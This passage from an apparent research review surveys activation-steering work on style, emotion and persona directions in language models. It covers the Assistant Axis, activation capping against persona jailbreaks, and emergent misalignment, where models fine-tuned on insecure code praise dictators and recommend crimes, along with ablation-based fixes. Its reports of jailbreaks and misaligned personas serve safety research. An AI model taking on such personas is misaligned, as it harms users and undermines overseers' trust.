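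The training pairs differ in meaning as well as style. In one example from the Shakespeare data, a travel budget of $2000 becomes a purse of "two thousand crowns", and in another the technology that powers a city becomes "magick". SVD can't separate style from meaning if the two change together.

The meaning score is also inconclusive. On the Chinese novel, DRESS scored only half a point above ITI for meaning, so nearly all of its advantage there came from style and fluency. An embedding also changes when only the wording does, so even a perfect restyling would score below 100%, and nobody measured how far below. Scoring GPT-4's own pairs would provide a reference value. The fluency score has a similar bias, because a modern chat model assigns low probability to archaic language however well it reads.

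One example suggests that DRESS preserves content better than ITI. When asked which of "these tourist attractions" is the most visited, the unedited model requested a list. With DRESS, the model made the same request in Shakespearean English, while with ITI it named the Great Wall of China and the Colosseum. A proper test would use factual questions with known answers.

### Style axes from a single prompt

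DRESS needs examples of a style chosen in advance. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) instead look for the styles a model already varies between when it answers a given prompt. They sample 30 completions of the prompt with fairly high randomness, average each completion's activations at the second-to-last layer, and run PCA on the 30 averages. To name each of the top two axes, they steer the model in both directions along it and have a Llama model describe the difference in one word, such as "formality".

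Eight people separately listed the style controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. An axis counted as a match if the embedding of its name had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with that of a request. For Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over nine repetitions, 72.8% of the axes matched a request (precision), and the two axes for each prompt matched 43.6% of each person's requests (recall). People asked for 3.9 controls per prompt on average, so Mallavarapu and Gu estimated that two axes could achieve a recall of at most about 51.7%.

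The recall figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The ceiling of 51.7% assumes that an axis can recover only one request from each person. If so, and 72.8% of axes match any request, recall should be at most about 38%. Recall was also 55% of precision at all 11 similarity thresholds the researchers tried, which is unlikely if they measured recall separately for each person.

Precision depends heavily on the matching threshold: in one repetition it was 62.5% at the chosen threshold and 25% when names had to match exactly. Running PCA on embeddings of the completions, without the model's activations, gave a precision of 38.4% and mostly picked up length and vocabulary, so the activations seem to add something. But an axis such as "formality" would suit almost any prompt. Comparing each prompt's axes with the requests for other prompts would show how much of the match is specific to the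 prompt.

In a separate test, people judged whether the steered texts fitted the axis names, and 75.6% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The method did much worse on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, with a precision of 35.3%, because the largest axes there reflected formatting and structure. That model's stylistic variation may lie along smaller components that the method discards. Sampling can reveal only the styles a model uses without being asked to, so thirty ordinary answers from Qwen are unlikely to vary in how Shakespearean they are.

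### What changing axes imply for a fixed subspace

A follow-up, *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), turned these axes into sliders in a writing tool. A prompt about a sudden thunderstorm produced sliders named "vividness", "sensory" and "dissonance", while an urgent message about a software crash produced "urgency", "formality" and "directness". Mallavarapu and Gu warn that designers shouldn't present such a slider as a stable attribute of the model, because its axis may not appear for another prompt, and a slider with the same name may have a different effect.

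This seems to count against a fixed style subspace like the one in DRESS, but it doesn't rule one out. Suppose the direction for formality is always (1, 0) and the direction for vividness is always (0, 1). If completions of a workplace prompt have a variance of 4 in formality and 1 in vividness, PCA ranks formality first, and if a descriptive prompt reverses the variances, it ranks vividness first. The top axis differs between the prompts even though their completions vary within the same plane.

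Alternatively, the direction for formality might differ between prompts, so no small fixed subspace would work for all of them. The axes' names can't distinguish these possibilities, and neither can the finding in *Sampling Reveals Style* that 82.5% of axes reappeared under a similar name when the sampling was repeated. Stacking the 40 axes from the 20 prompts and applying SVD would help. If the prompts share a plane, nearly all of the 40 vectors would lie in two dimensions, whereas unrelated axes would spread over many. DRESS's adaptive strengths can allow for prompts that emphasise different directions, but not for directions that change between prompts.

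DimSteer's user study suggests that the axes are useful, but that each may change more than the quality it is named for. Sixteen people revised texts with sliders and with ordinary prompts. They took 3.2 minutes per task with sliders and 5.7 with prompts, and rated the results about equally. They gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 when asked whether a slider changed only what its name described. Sliders can also have names that are close in meaning, even though PCA always makes its axes perpendicular. For a prompt about a night market, the sliders were "vivid", "sensational" and "atmosphere".

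### One direction per emotion

When a writer knows which style they want, a supervised vector may still be the better tool. In preliminary tests for *Sampling Reveals Style*, difference-in-means vectors steered more strongly than the PCA axes. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested whether people notice the effect of such a vector. Style vectors, which members of the same group introduced in 2024, need no matched pairs. For a target style t and s other styles c₁ to cₛ, the vector at each layer is

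v(t) = mean(t) − (1/s) Σ mean(cⱼ)

Diallo and colleagues computed vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added the vectors at every layer of a version of Llama-3-8B. Each of 190 participants then rated 48 texts, covering every emotion at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. The table shows how strongly participants perceived the intended emotion, on a scale from 0 to 7.

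| Emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

One direction per layer was enough to produce a change that readers noticed for five of the six emotions. The texts became harder to understand as the steering strength rose, but a strength of around 0.15 had a reliable effect and kept them comprehensible. Joy peaked at 4.63 before the strength reached its maximum.

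The failure for surprise may be due to a short vector, so it doesn't show that surprise needs more directions. The vectors aren't scaled to a common length, so the same strength moves the activations further for some emotions than for others. A shortage of data is a less likely cause, since there were 5,839 comments for surprise and only 881 for disgust.

The emotions may also share directions. When Diallo and colleagues steered towards anger, an automatic classifier's score for disgust rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5, while its score for anger rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. Classifier error may partly explain this, because the classifier is right only 66% of the time on a balanced test and human readers did perceive more anger.

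### Three heads in one layer

Adding a vector to the whole residual stream may do more damage than necessary if a trait enters the stream at only a few places. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) looks for those places by computing difference-in-means vectors for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, at the input and output of each layer's components. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona's direction in the residual stream changes gradually in early layers, turns sharply when layer 20 adds its attention output, and stays nearly constant afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, the turn comes at layer 14.

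To find the heads responsible, Izawa and colleagues took the dot product of each head's contribution with the persona vector for the layer's total attention output. That output is the sum of the heads' contributions, so the scores add up to the vector's squared length, and each score is one head's share of it. In each model, the same three heads ranked highest for all six personas. They call these Style Modulation Heads, although they tested personas and not literary styles such as Shakespeare's.

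They then gave Qwen prompts that call for each persona and set the output of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then also in layer 15, and finally in layer 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while zeroing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and MMLU accuracy held steady. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, also held steady for layers 20 and 15. They don't claim the same for layer 19, so instruction following probably starts to decline there. Because the persona came from a prompt, a model that follows instructions less well would also show less of the persona.

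The stable MMLU scores are weak evidence that the model was undamaged, and the coherence scores are more informative. In the same study, strong steering of the residual stream made the text incoherent, while MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination.

Steering only the three heads generally gave a better trade-off than steering the residual stream. For the humorous persona in Qwen, the highest average trait score with coherence of at least 80 out of 100 was 60.7 when steering the heads and 17.8 when steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. Six personas were each strengthened and suppressed, and steering the heads did best in 11 of the 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were the harmful personas when strengthened. For these personas, steering the residual stream also sometimes reduced MMLU and IFEval scores less than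 steering the heads did.

These results show where the personas arise, but not how many dimensions they have. The method finds one vector per head for each persona, but three heads with 128 outputs each could write along up to 384 independent directions.

In DRESS, Ma and colleagues found heads sensitive to style in every layer, which seems to contradict the concentration in a single layer. But they chose heads by how well a probe could read the style at the end of an answer already in that style. Many heads would respond to archaic words in the text without helping to produce them. Silencing DRESS's 64 heads one layer at a time would show which of them the model uses to write in a style. The concentration in a single layer may also be particular to smaller models, since Izawa and colleagues found Style Modulation Heads spread over several layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B.

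## The Assistant, other characters and the Big Five traits

Most of the studies so far examine how many directions a single trait needs. A model can also play hundreds of characters, and in *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues studied how many dimensions those characters share in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues used a language model to help draw up a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. The model under study answered the same 240 questions with each prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role.

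A second model classified each response as full role-play, partial role-play (still identifying as an AI) or no role-play. Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and kept each average based on at least ten responses. A role such as "robot" could contribute two vectors. They subtracted the overall mean from these role vectors and applied PCA. They repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, using contrast pairs as in the persona vector recipe.

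| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components for 70% of the variance among roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Components for 70% of the variance among traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

If the role vectors were unrelated and equally long, reaching 70% would take 260 to 330 components, so the characters share a good deal of structure.

Across 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the components of this "persona space" accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. The share is hard to interpret because the model was presumably answering as the Assistant in most of these chats. Either the Assistant's character varies a lot from chat to chat, or the components also capture other differences, such as formality or code versus prose. The number of components also matters,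 since a fifth of the variance would be remarkable for four directions but not for several hundred.

Lu and colleagues then ran Gemma's role-play responses through its base model, the version before assistant training. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals, which suggests that the structure comes largely from pretraining. The base model represents finished role-play in much the same way, but it did not generate these responses, so the result doesn't show whether it would produce the same range of characters. The individual role vectors had even higher similarities, above 0.99, but raw averages share a large common part that raises all such similarities.

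### The Assistant at one end

In all three models, the first component runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. Agreement drops quickly after the first component. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separates collective beings, such as a swarm, from individuals, such as a teenager (correlation 0.89), but Gemma's second component is different. Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to those of the other two models.

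The default Assistant lies close to the edge of this space. On a scale from 0 to 1 that spans all the role vectors, it was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis at each layer:

v = mean(default Assistant) − mean(roles played fully)

At the middle layer, the difference had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. They recommend using the difference rather than the component because PCA isn't guaranteed to produce an Assistant axis. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to one of the three models, the default Assistant was not at either end of the first component.

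The design also makes such an axis more likely. Qwen's 463 vectors come from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles contributed one version that identifies as an AI and another that doesn't. PCA would tend to find that contrast whichever roles were on the list, because it recurs in every pair. The pairs can't be the whole explanation, though, because the trait map has none and its first component looks similar, with calm and conscientious at one end and flippant and impulsive at the other.

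Steering along the axis changes behaviour as expected. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it if it wasn't steered, but claimed to have been born in São Paulo when steered away from the Assistant. Stronger steering in that direction tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, while the same questions without a persona drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

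Models also move along the axis without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. A regression on the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model therefore seems to be responding to the current message more than drifting gradually, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

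One axis isn't enough to tell harmful characters from harmless ones. A model's position on the axis while playing a role correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

To keep a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum on its position along the axis. With v scaled to length one and τ as the minimum, activation capping changes each activation to

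h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 5. Capping changes an activation of (3, 2) to (5, 2), because its component along v is below τ, and leaves (6, 2) unchanged. Projecting out the axis would turn both into (0, 2).

Lu and colleagues tried four values for the minimum, taken from the distribution of 912,000 responses, and the 25th percentile worked best. They add that this is about the default Assistant's average, which is puzzling. If the Assistant is at the extreme end, its average should be a high percentile, because most other responses should fall below it. Counting percentiles from the Assistant end would resolve this. If the minimum really is the Assistant's average, capping changes roughly half of its normal activations as well as the unusual ones.

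Capping had to cover several layers to be useful. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly. If the jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 89% of the time, they still worked about 26% to 35% of the time after capping.

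These numbers probably overstate the benefit a little, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using results on the same kinds of test. They also ranked settings by the summed change across the benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. Replaying conversations gave some further support for capping. In one, uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, while capped Qwen answered cautiously and suggested healthier behaviour.

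Capping doesn't test whether the axis is necessary for the Assistant's character. Deleting the axis would set every activation's position along it to zero. Zero may lie on the role-playing side, so deletion could push the model away from its usual character.

### Where the small number comes from

The number of components depends partly on averaging. If a pirate is cheerful in half its answers and menacing in the other half, its role vector falls in between and the difference disappears. The 4 to 19 components therefore describe how characters differ on average, and a single character could vary along many more directions. Small samples can add components unrelated to character, because an average of 10 responses has 120 times the sampling variance of an average of 1,200, and its responses may come from different questions.

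The choice of roles matters too, because PCA ranks a direction by how much the listed roles vary along it. If half of 400 roles sit 4 units further along a direction than the rest, the variance along it is 4. If only five roles do, the variance is about 0.2, so the direction ranks far lower even if those five are the dangerous ones. Adding a hundred villains to the list would raise the direction's rank without any change in the model.

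Evidence from human ratings also suggests that the structure isn't just a product of one list. Geng and colleagues compared their 385 trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B with 77.4 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters. For every pair of traits, they measured how similar the two directions were in the model and how closely the two ratings correlated across characters. These two measures correlated at 0.77. The model seems to have learned its arrangement of traits from the way people describe one another.

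Part of that agreement may come from the prompts, which named characters from the same set of ratings. On 220 traits that could be extracted with or without names, the correlation was 0.775 with names and 0.635 without, which is still substantial. But agreement with people doesn't show how many dimensions there are, because a list full of near-synonyms, such as "kind", "friendly" and "forgiving", would produce few components in both people and models.

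Some alignment researchers expect a much larger structure, and hope that perhaps a thousand dimensions would describe how a model's behaviours are linked, so that training which changes one behaviour predictably changes others. That is far more than 19 dimensions but far fewer than a model's billions of parameters. They reason from pretraining text, in which knowing one thing about a writer and the situation helps predict many others. They also worry that correcting behaviour within these dimensions would push the unwanted behaviour into dimensions that nobody monitors.

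The figure of a thousand is a guess, and the role vectors can't confirm or refute it because 463 vectors span at most 462 dimensions after centring. The two figures also count different things, since one concerns average activations at a single layer and the other concerns links between behaviours throughout training. Both would be right if a model had a few large differences between characters and hundreds of small ones. The large differences may be enough for monitoring, but an edit meant to remove a harmful character would also have to account for the small ones.

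Larger models may also need more dimensions. The number of components rises with size from Gemma (27 billion parameters) to Qwen (32 billion) and Llama (70 billion), but these are only three models, each from a different family. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. A larger study could fit the components on half of the roles, measure how well they describe the other half, and repeat this as more roles are added. The number of components needed probably reflects the model if it levels off, but if it keeps rising, the 4 to 19 components mostly reflect how many roles were tested.

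### Big Five vectors that add and scale

Psychologists have their own low-dimensional description of character, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extracted a persona vector for each end of the five scales, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. They then added multiples of each vector at one layer and had a language model score the responses for the trait from 0 to 100. Four of the ten vectors show how much the effect varied:

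| Trait | Coefficient −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model already scored about as high on dependability as the scale allowed, so steering could only lower its score. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect on self-interest to safety training, but a poorly estimated vector could also explain it.

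The ten vectors are described as approximately orthogonal, but this can apply only between different scales. The two ends of one scale point in nearly opposite directions, so the ten vectors fill about five dimensions. Some vectors from different scales also overlap. For example, "nervous" and "careless" have a positive similarity. The variance shares in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* suggest that the overlap may be larger in other models. Either way, five traits are consistent with a persona space that has 4 to 19 main components.

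To test combinations of vectors, Feng and colleagues turned a 44-item personality questionnaire into scenarios and scored the steered model's responses. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Adding "outgoing" while subtracting "compassionate" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness, which shows that the two traits can move separately. A third test, subtracting "solitary" from "outgoing", is less informative because the two vectors are nearly opposite, so the subtraction is close to adding more of "outgoing".

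Feng and colleagues also report that questionnaire scores rose linearly with the coefficient, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. But scores can correlate that strongly without rising linearly. In the table above, "nervous" rises by 6, 33 and 51 points in successive steps, yet its correlation with the coefficient is 0.95.

On PersonalityBench, an existing test, steering scored 9.60 on average and supervised fine-tuning 9.61. If the scale ends at 10, both scores are too close to the maximum to show much difference between the methods. By this measure, though, adding vectors can make a model express a requested personality about as well as training can. In an extended version of the method, the model predicts a coefficient for each trait before every reply, and steering adds the sum of the trait vectors weighted by those coefficients. This version won up to 91% of comparisons on a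 new set of 800 dialogue scenarios.

### Why adding can work when removal doesn't

Feng and colleagues suppress a trait only by subtracting its vector, not by projecting it out. *The Steerable Self* compares these two kinds of edit, adding or subtracting a vector and projecting one out, for the Big Five in small Llama models. Adding a difference-in-means vector consistently moved each trait up or down, and raised judges' scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither projecting out a direction nor steering with a probe's direction reliably affected behaviour.

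The distinction between reading and writing directions could explain why the probe failed. In the earlier two-entry example, the groups differed by (2, 1), but the best probe's weights were proportional to (2, 100). Adding enough of the probe's direction to raise the first entry by 2 would raise the second by 100, a thousand times its usual spread, and push the activation far from anything the model normally produces.

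Projection may have failed because there was little to remove. Suppose a model's position along the extraversion direction is 4 when it plays an extravert, −3 when it plays an introvert and 0.5 when nobody specifies either. Adding or subtracting 4 moves the unprompted model to 4.5 or −3.5, which readers would notice. Projecting out the direction only moves it from 0.5 to 0. By contrast, removing the refusal direction makes a large change because harmful requests strongly activate it. A trait with two opposite ends may also have no meaningful "off" position, since the absence of extraversion could mean introversion or an average personality.

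Alternatively, the model may represent extraversion along several directions, so that deleting one leaves the rest. Only this explanation implies that the trait has more than one dimension. Testing it would require prompts that already call for strong extraversion. If deleting one direction still had no effect on those prompts, but deleting several reduced extraversion more than deleting a random subspace of the same size, that would support a multi-dimensional account.

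The trait could also come back from earlier tokens, as Beckmann and Butlin found in a small experiment. They used a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. The model stores information from earlier tokens for attention to use later, and they shifted this stored information along the Assistant Axis by about 15%, only for the model's own past replies. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without the edit, and a language model in all ten with it. An edit that affects only the current token would not change the information stored from earlier ones.

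Results for other traits suggest that removal can at least partly work when a prompt elicits the trait strongly. Izawa and colleagues sharply reduced prompted personas by silencing a few attention heads, and Malik and ElSherief lowered emoji use by a quarter to a half by deleting the emoji subspace. The negative result for projection in *The Steerable Self* could therefore come from the choice of prompts, which makes it weaker evidence than the paper's finding that mean-difference directions are sufficient to shift the Big Five.

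### Personalities in the weights

Another way to isolate a personality is to delete weights. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, did this for the 16 Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme that sorts people by four either-or letters, such as I for introvert or E for extravert. They ran a small set of example answers for each type through the model and scored every weight by multiplying its size by the average size of its input:

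score = |w| × mean(|input|)

The method keeps the highest-scoring weights for each output and sets the rest to zero, without any training. With 60% of the weights removed, the better of two versions gave Llama-2-13B the intended type 75% of the time, which would be 12 of the 16 types.

The resulting subnetworks are mostly the same. Masks for introverts and extraverts differed by only 1.34% on average, and the other three letters gave differences of 0.75% to 1.08%. The questionnaire's four letters need not correspond to equally distinct dimensions in the model, and the letters with the smallest differences were also the hardest to control. For example, the activations of the INFJ and INFP versions of the model had a cosine similarity of 0.99 near the output, and attempts to produce INFJ often produced INFP.

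Ye and colleagues then restored single weight matrices in a Llama-3-8B model pruned to behave as an INFP. Restoring one in an early feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, changed the model's answers from 17 feeling and 3 thinking to 11 feeling and 9 thinking. Restoring one in an attention layer made little difference. No single restoration brought back the original personality, so the change doesn't depend on any one matrix.

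They report that general abilities fell by 1.6% or less, but their own scores show a larger loss. With the more damaging method, Llama-3-8B fell 1.6 points on MMLU, from 37.8% to 36.2%, and 2.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 67.5% to 65.3%. Guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%, so even the 1.6-point drop is considerable, at about an eighth of the model's advantage over guessing. Comparing these results with those from a mask made from neutral text would show how much of the loss is ordinary pruning damage and how much comes from selecting a personality.

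### The model's picture of its user

Models also represent the person they are talking to. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* divides this representation into the user's knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with several subcategories. These formed coherent low-dimensional subspaces rather than a single "user" direction. Projections onto directions within these subspaces predicted whether the model would refuse a given prompt, and editing activations along those directions changed the user profile the model inferred.

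Predicting refusals from the user's profile doesn't show that the profile causes them. A request for help with a crime is harmful and also reveals bad intent, so the intent direction may partly measure how harmful the request is. Researchers could separate the two by testing the same borderline request with different user profiles, or by checking whether editing the profile changes refusal. The researchers' categories also influence how many dimensions they can find, as with the roles.

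The Assistant Axis may also carry information about the user. In a second small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin capped Qwen's activations only while it wrote its own replies. Throughout the conversation, positions along the axis on the user's tokens were almost the same as without capping. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model reuses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns. The user's messages were the same in both runs, so a simpler possibility is that the axis responds to the style and subject of whatever text the model is reading. On either account, the direction has different roles on different tokens. Lu and colleagues capped every token in their benchmark tests, so their edit may also have changed how the model represented the user. Capping only the model's own tokens would avoid directly editing activations on the user's tokens.

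## Misaligned personas produced by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model a harmful character that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports can also cause it. When the researchers presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the difference must come from the apparent intent behind the code.

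The usual explanation is a change of persona. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects a helpful Assistant. Someone who provides insecure code without a warning is more likely to be malicious than helpful, so training on such code moves the model towards malicious characters, which changes its behaviour on every topic. Costa and Vicente call this assistant-persona reweighting. Miles Wang and colleagues supported this explanation in 2025 by finding a feature in GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature increased emergent misalignment, and weakening the feature reduced it.

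In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. Fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful responses to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training data. Across four models, the correlation averaged −0.75 after training on insecure code, but only −0.08 when the researchers instead prompted the original models to be evil.

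The evil-prompt correlations behind that second average ranged widely, from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo-3.1-32B the evil prompt and the fine-tuning gave almost the same result (−0.66 and −0.65). Li and colleagues also averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, both of which tend to strengthen a correlation. Their results rule out a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but not one that is more active on some prompts than others.

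### Concept ablation fine-tuning

If harmful training moves a model along particular directions, blocking those directions during training might leave only the narrow skill. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tested this with a method they call CAFT:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and find candidate directions, either by applying PCA to the difference between its activations before and after training or by using a sparse autoencoder.
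2. Read the texts that score highest or lowest along each direction, and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts. With insecure code, some of these responded to violence, secrets or illegal activity.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on the same data, projecting the selected subspace out of its activations throughout training.
4. Stop projecting, and use the finished model normally.

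The researchers look for directions using only the training data or the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts, so they don't need to have seen the model misbehave. But they still have to judge what each direction means.

With PCA directions, CAFT reduced misaligned responses by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, although the paper's introduction reports a tenfold reduction. The models could still write insecure code. They were also much less misaligned than models that were trained on fewer examples and wrote equally insecure code, so CAFT doesn't work just by making the model learn less. The directions the researchers selected also worked better than random principal components or the top ones.

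In two other tasks, every training example contained a misleading cue. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but gender stereotypes about professions always gave the same answer as the grammar. In the other, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to learn to ignore one. On tests where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, CAFT raised accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in some cases. It failed when the two questions were about subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate features for such similar concepts.

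Projecting out one direction during training may be enough to produce part of this effect. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) projected out the difference in means between misaligned and aligned responses while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Afterwards, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose responses were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was projected out instead. The rate of insecure code was 8.0% with the persona direction removed and 10.4% with the random one removed. This was a single training run. The reduction in misalignment was smaller than CAFT's, but the models and tests differ too much to attribute the difference to CAFT's extra directions.

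Removing persona directions during training can also stop the model from learning the intended skill. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned to give reckless advice in one domain. Four directions were removed at each edited layer. They were found by comparing the original model's activations on the same response after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a careful speaker. Projecting them out during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. But the score for giving bad advice in the trained domain also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000.

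A well-meaning security teacher might also use the skill of writing insecure code, whereas giving reckless advice is already part of a reckless persona. This may explain why the skill survived in one case and not in the other. The two scores in the Qwen2.5-14B experiment also come from the same alignment scale, so any edit that made all responses more aligned would lower both.

### Deletion or steering

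Projecting out a subspace sets the activation's component there to zero, but zero may not be neutral. Chen and colleagues tested CAFT on data that make models evil or sycophantic, and noted that the original model's activations had negative projections onto these traits. If the component is −3, setting it to 0 is the same as adding three units of the trait. CAFT might therefore work like their own method, which adds the unwanted vector during training.

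Suppose the component starts at −3 and the harmful data are easiest to fit when it is +2. Ordinary training has to raise it by 5. If the researchers add a vector that raises the component by 3 during training, the model only has to learn a change of 2, and the component falls to −1 when they stop adding the vector. On this account, CAFT would prevent misalignment by supplying some of it during training.

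Unlike adding a vector, projection also removes the part of the gradient (the signal used to update the weights) that passes through the subspace. The model can't reduce its training error by changing a component that the projection always resets to zero. The CAFT paper argues that resetting the component to any fixed value would also block the gradient, but acknowledges that the choice of value could steer the model.

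They then tested the two effects separately on Qwen and Mistral. Changing the activations but letting the gradient through worked nearly as well as full CAFT in one model and didn't reduce misalignment at all in the other. In that second model, blocking only the gradient recovered most of CAFT's effect. Steering could therefore explain the result in only one of the models.

Blocking only the gradient failed in the model where changing the activations had worked. Casademunt suggests that zeroing may have steered this model towards misalignment. Without that steering, training could make later layers respond more strongly to the blocked directions, or it could use other misaligned directions. If it used other directions, the selected subspace didn't contain every direction that can produce the behaviour.

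Drake and Eberstadt show how much the sign of a shift can matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona. Broad misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, whereas steering along random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%. The arithmetic above would predict a rise. If steering subtracts 4 during training, the component starts at −7 and has to rise by 9 to reach +2. When the steering stops, it is at +6.

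To test whether CAFT steers the model or deletes information from it, researchers could subtract aligned activations from misaligned ones, project the difference onto the removed subspace, and measure the original model's average component along that projection. If the average is negative, setting the component to zero pushes the model towards misalignment. They could also project the subspace out of the original model, without any training, and count its misaligned responses.

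Training several models with the component fixed at different values would be a more decisive test of whether CAFT works by blocking the subspace or by steering. Fixing the component at −3, its original average, would still block the gradient but wouldn't shift the average activation, as with the neutral-average correction described earlier. Blocking would explain CAFT's effect if misalignment fell as much at −3 as at 0, while steering would explain it if misalignment fell only at 0 or above.

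### Removing the direction after training

Projecting a direction out of an already misaligned model tests whether the misalignment still depends on that direction. Drake and Eberstadt did this with a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice. They chose it because training all the weights on insecure code had produced almost no broad misalignment. The unedited model gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Removing its own persona direction across a selected band of layers lowered this to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing a persona direction taken from a model trained on insecure code didn't lower it either.

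Two other studies made similar edits. The table shows the relative change in the rate of misaligned responses.

| Study and model | What was removed | Change in misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5-32B | The model's own direction | −54% |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Qwen2.5-14B | Four directions per layer from the original model | −36% |
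| Li and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B | The model's own direction | −71% |
| Li and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B | The direction from a model trained on insecure code | +241% |

The misalignment that remains in Drake and Eberstadt's model could come from further directions, but there are at least three other explanations. Errors in estimating the direction probably don't explain much of the remaining misalignment, because directions estimated from separate halves of the responses agreed closely, with a corrected reliability of about 0.98. If the errors are random, projecting out the estimated direction would leave only about 14% of the true direction's length.

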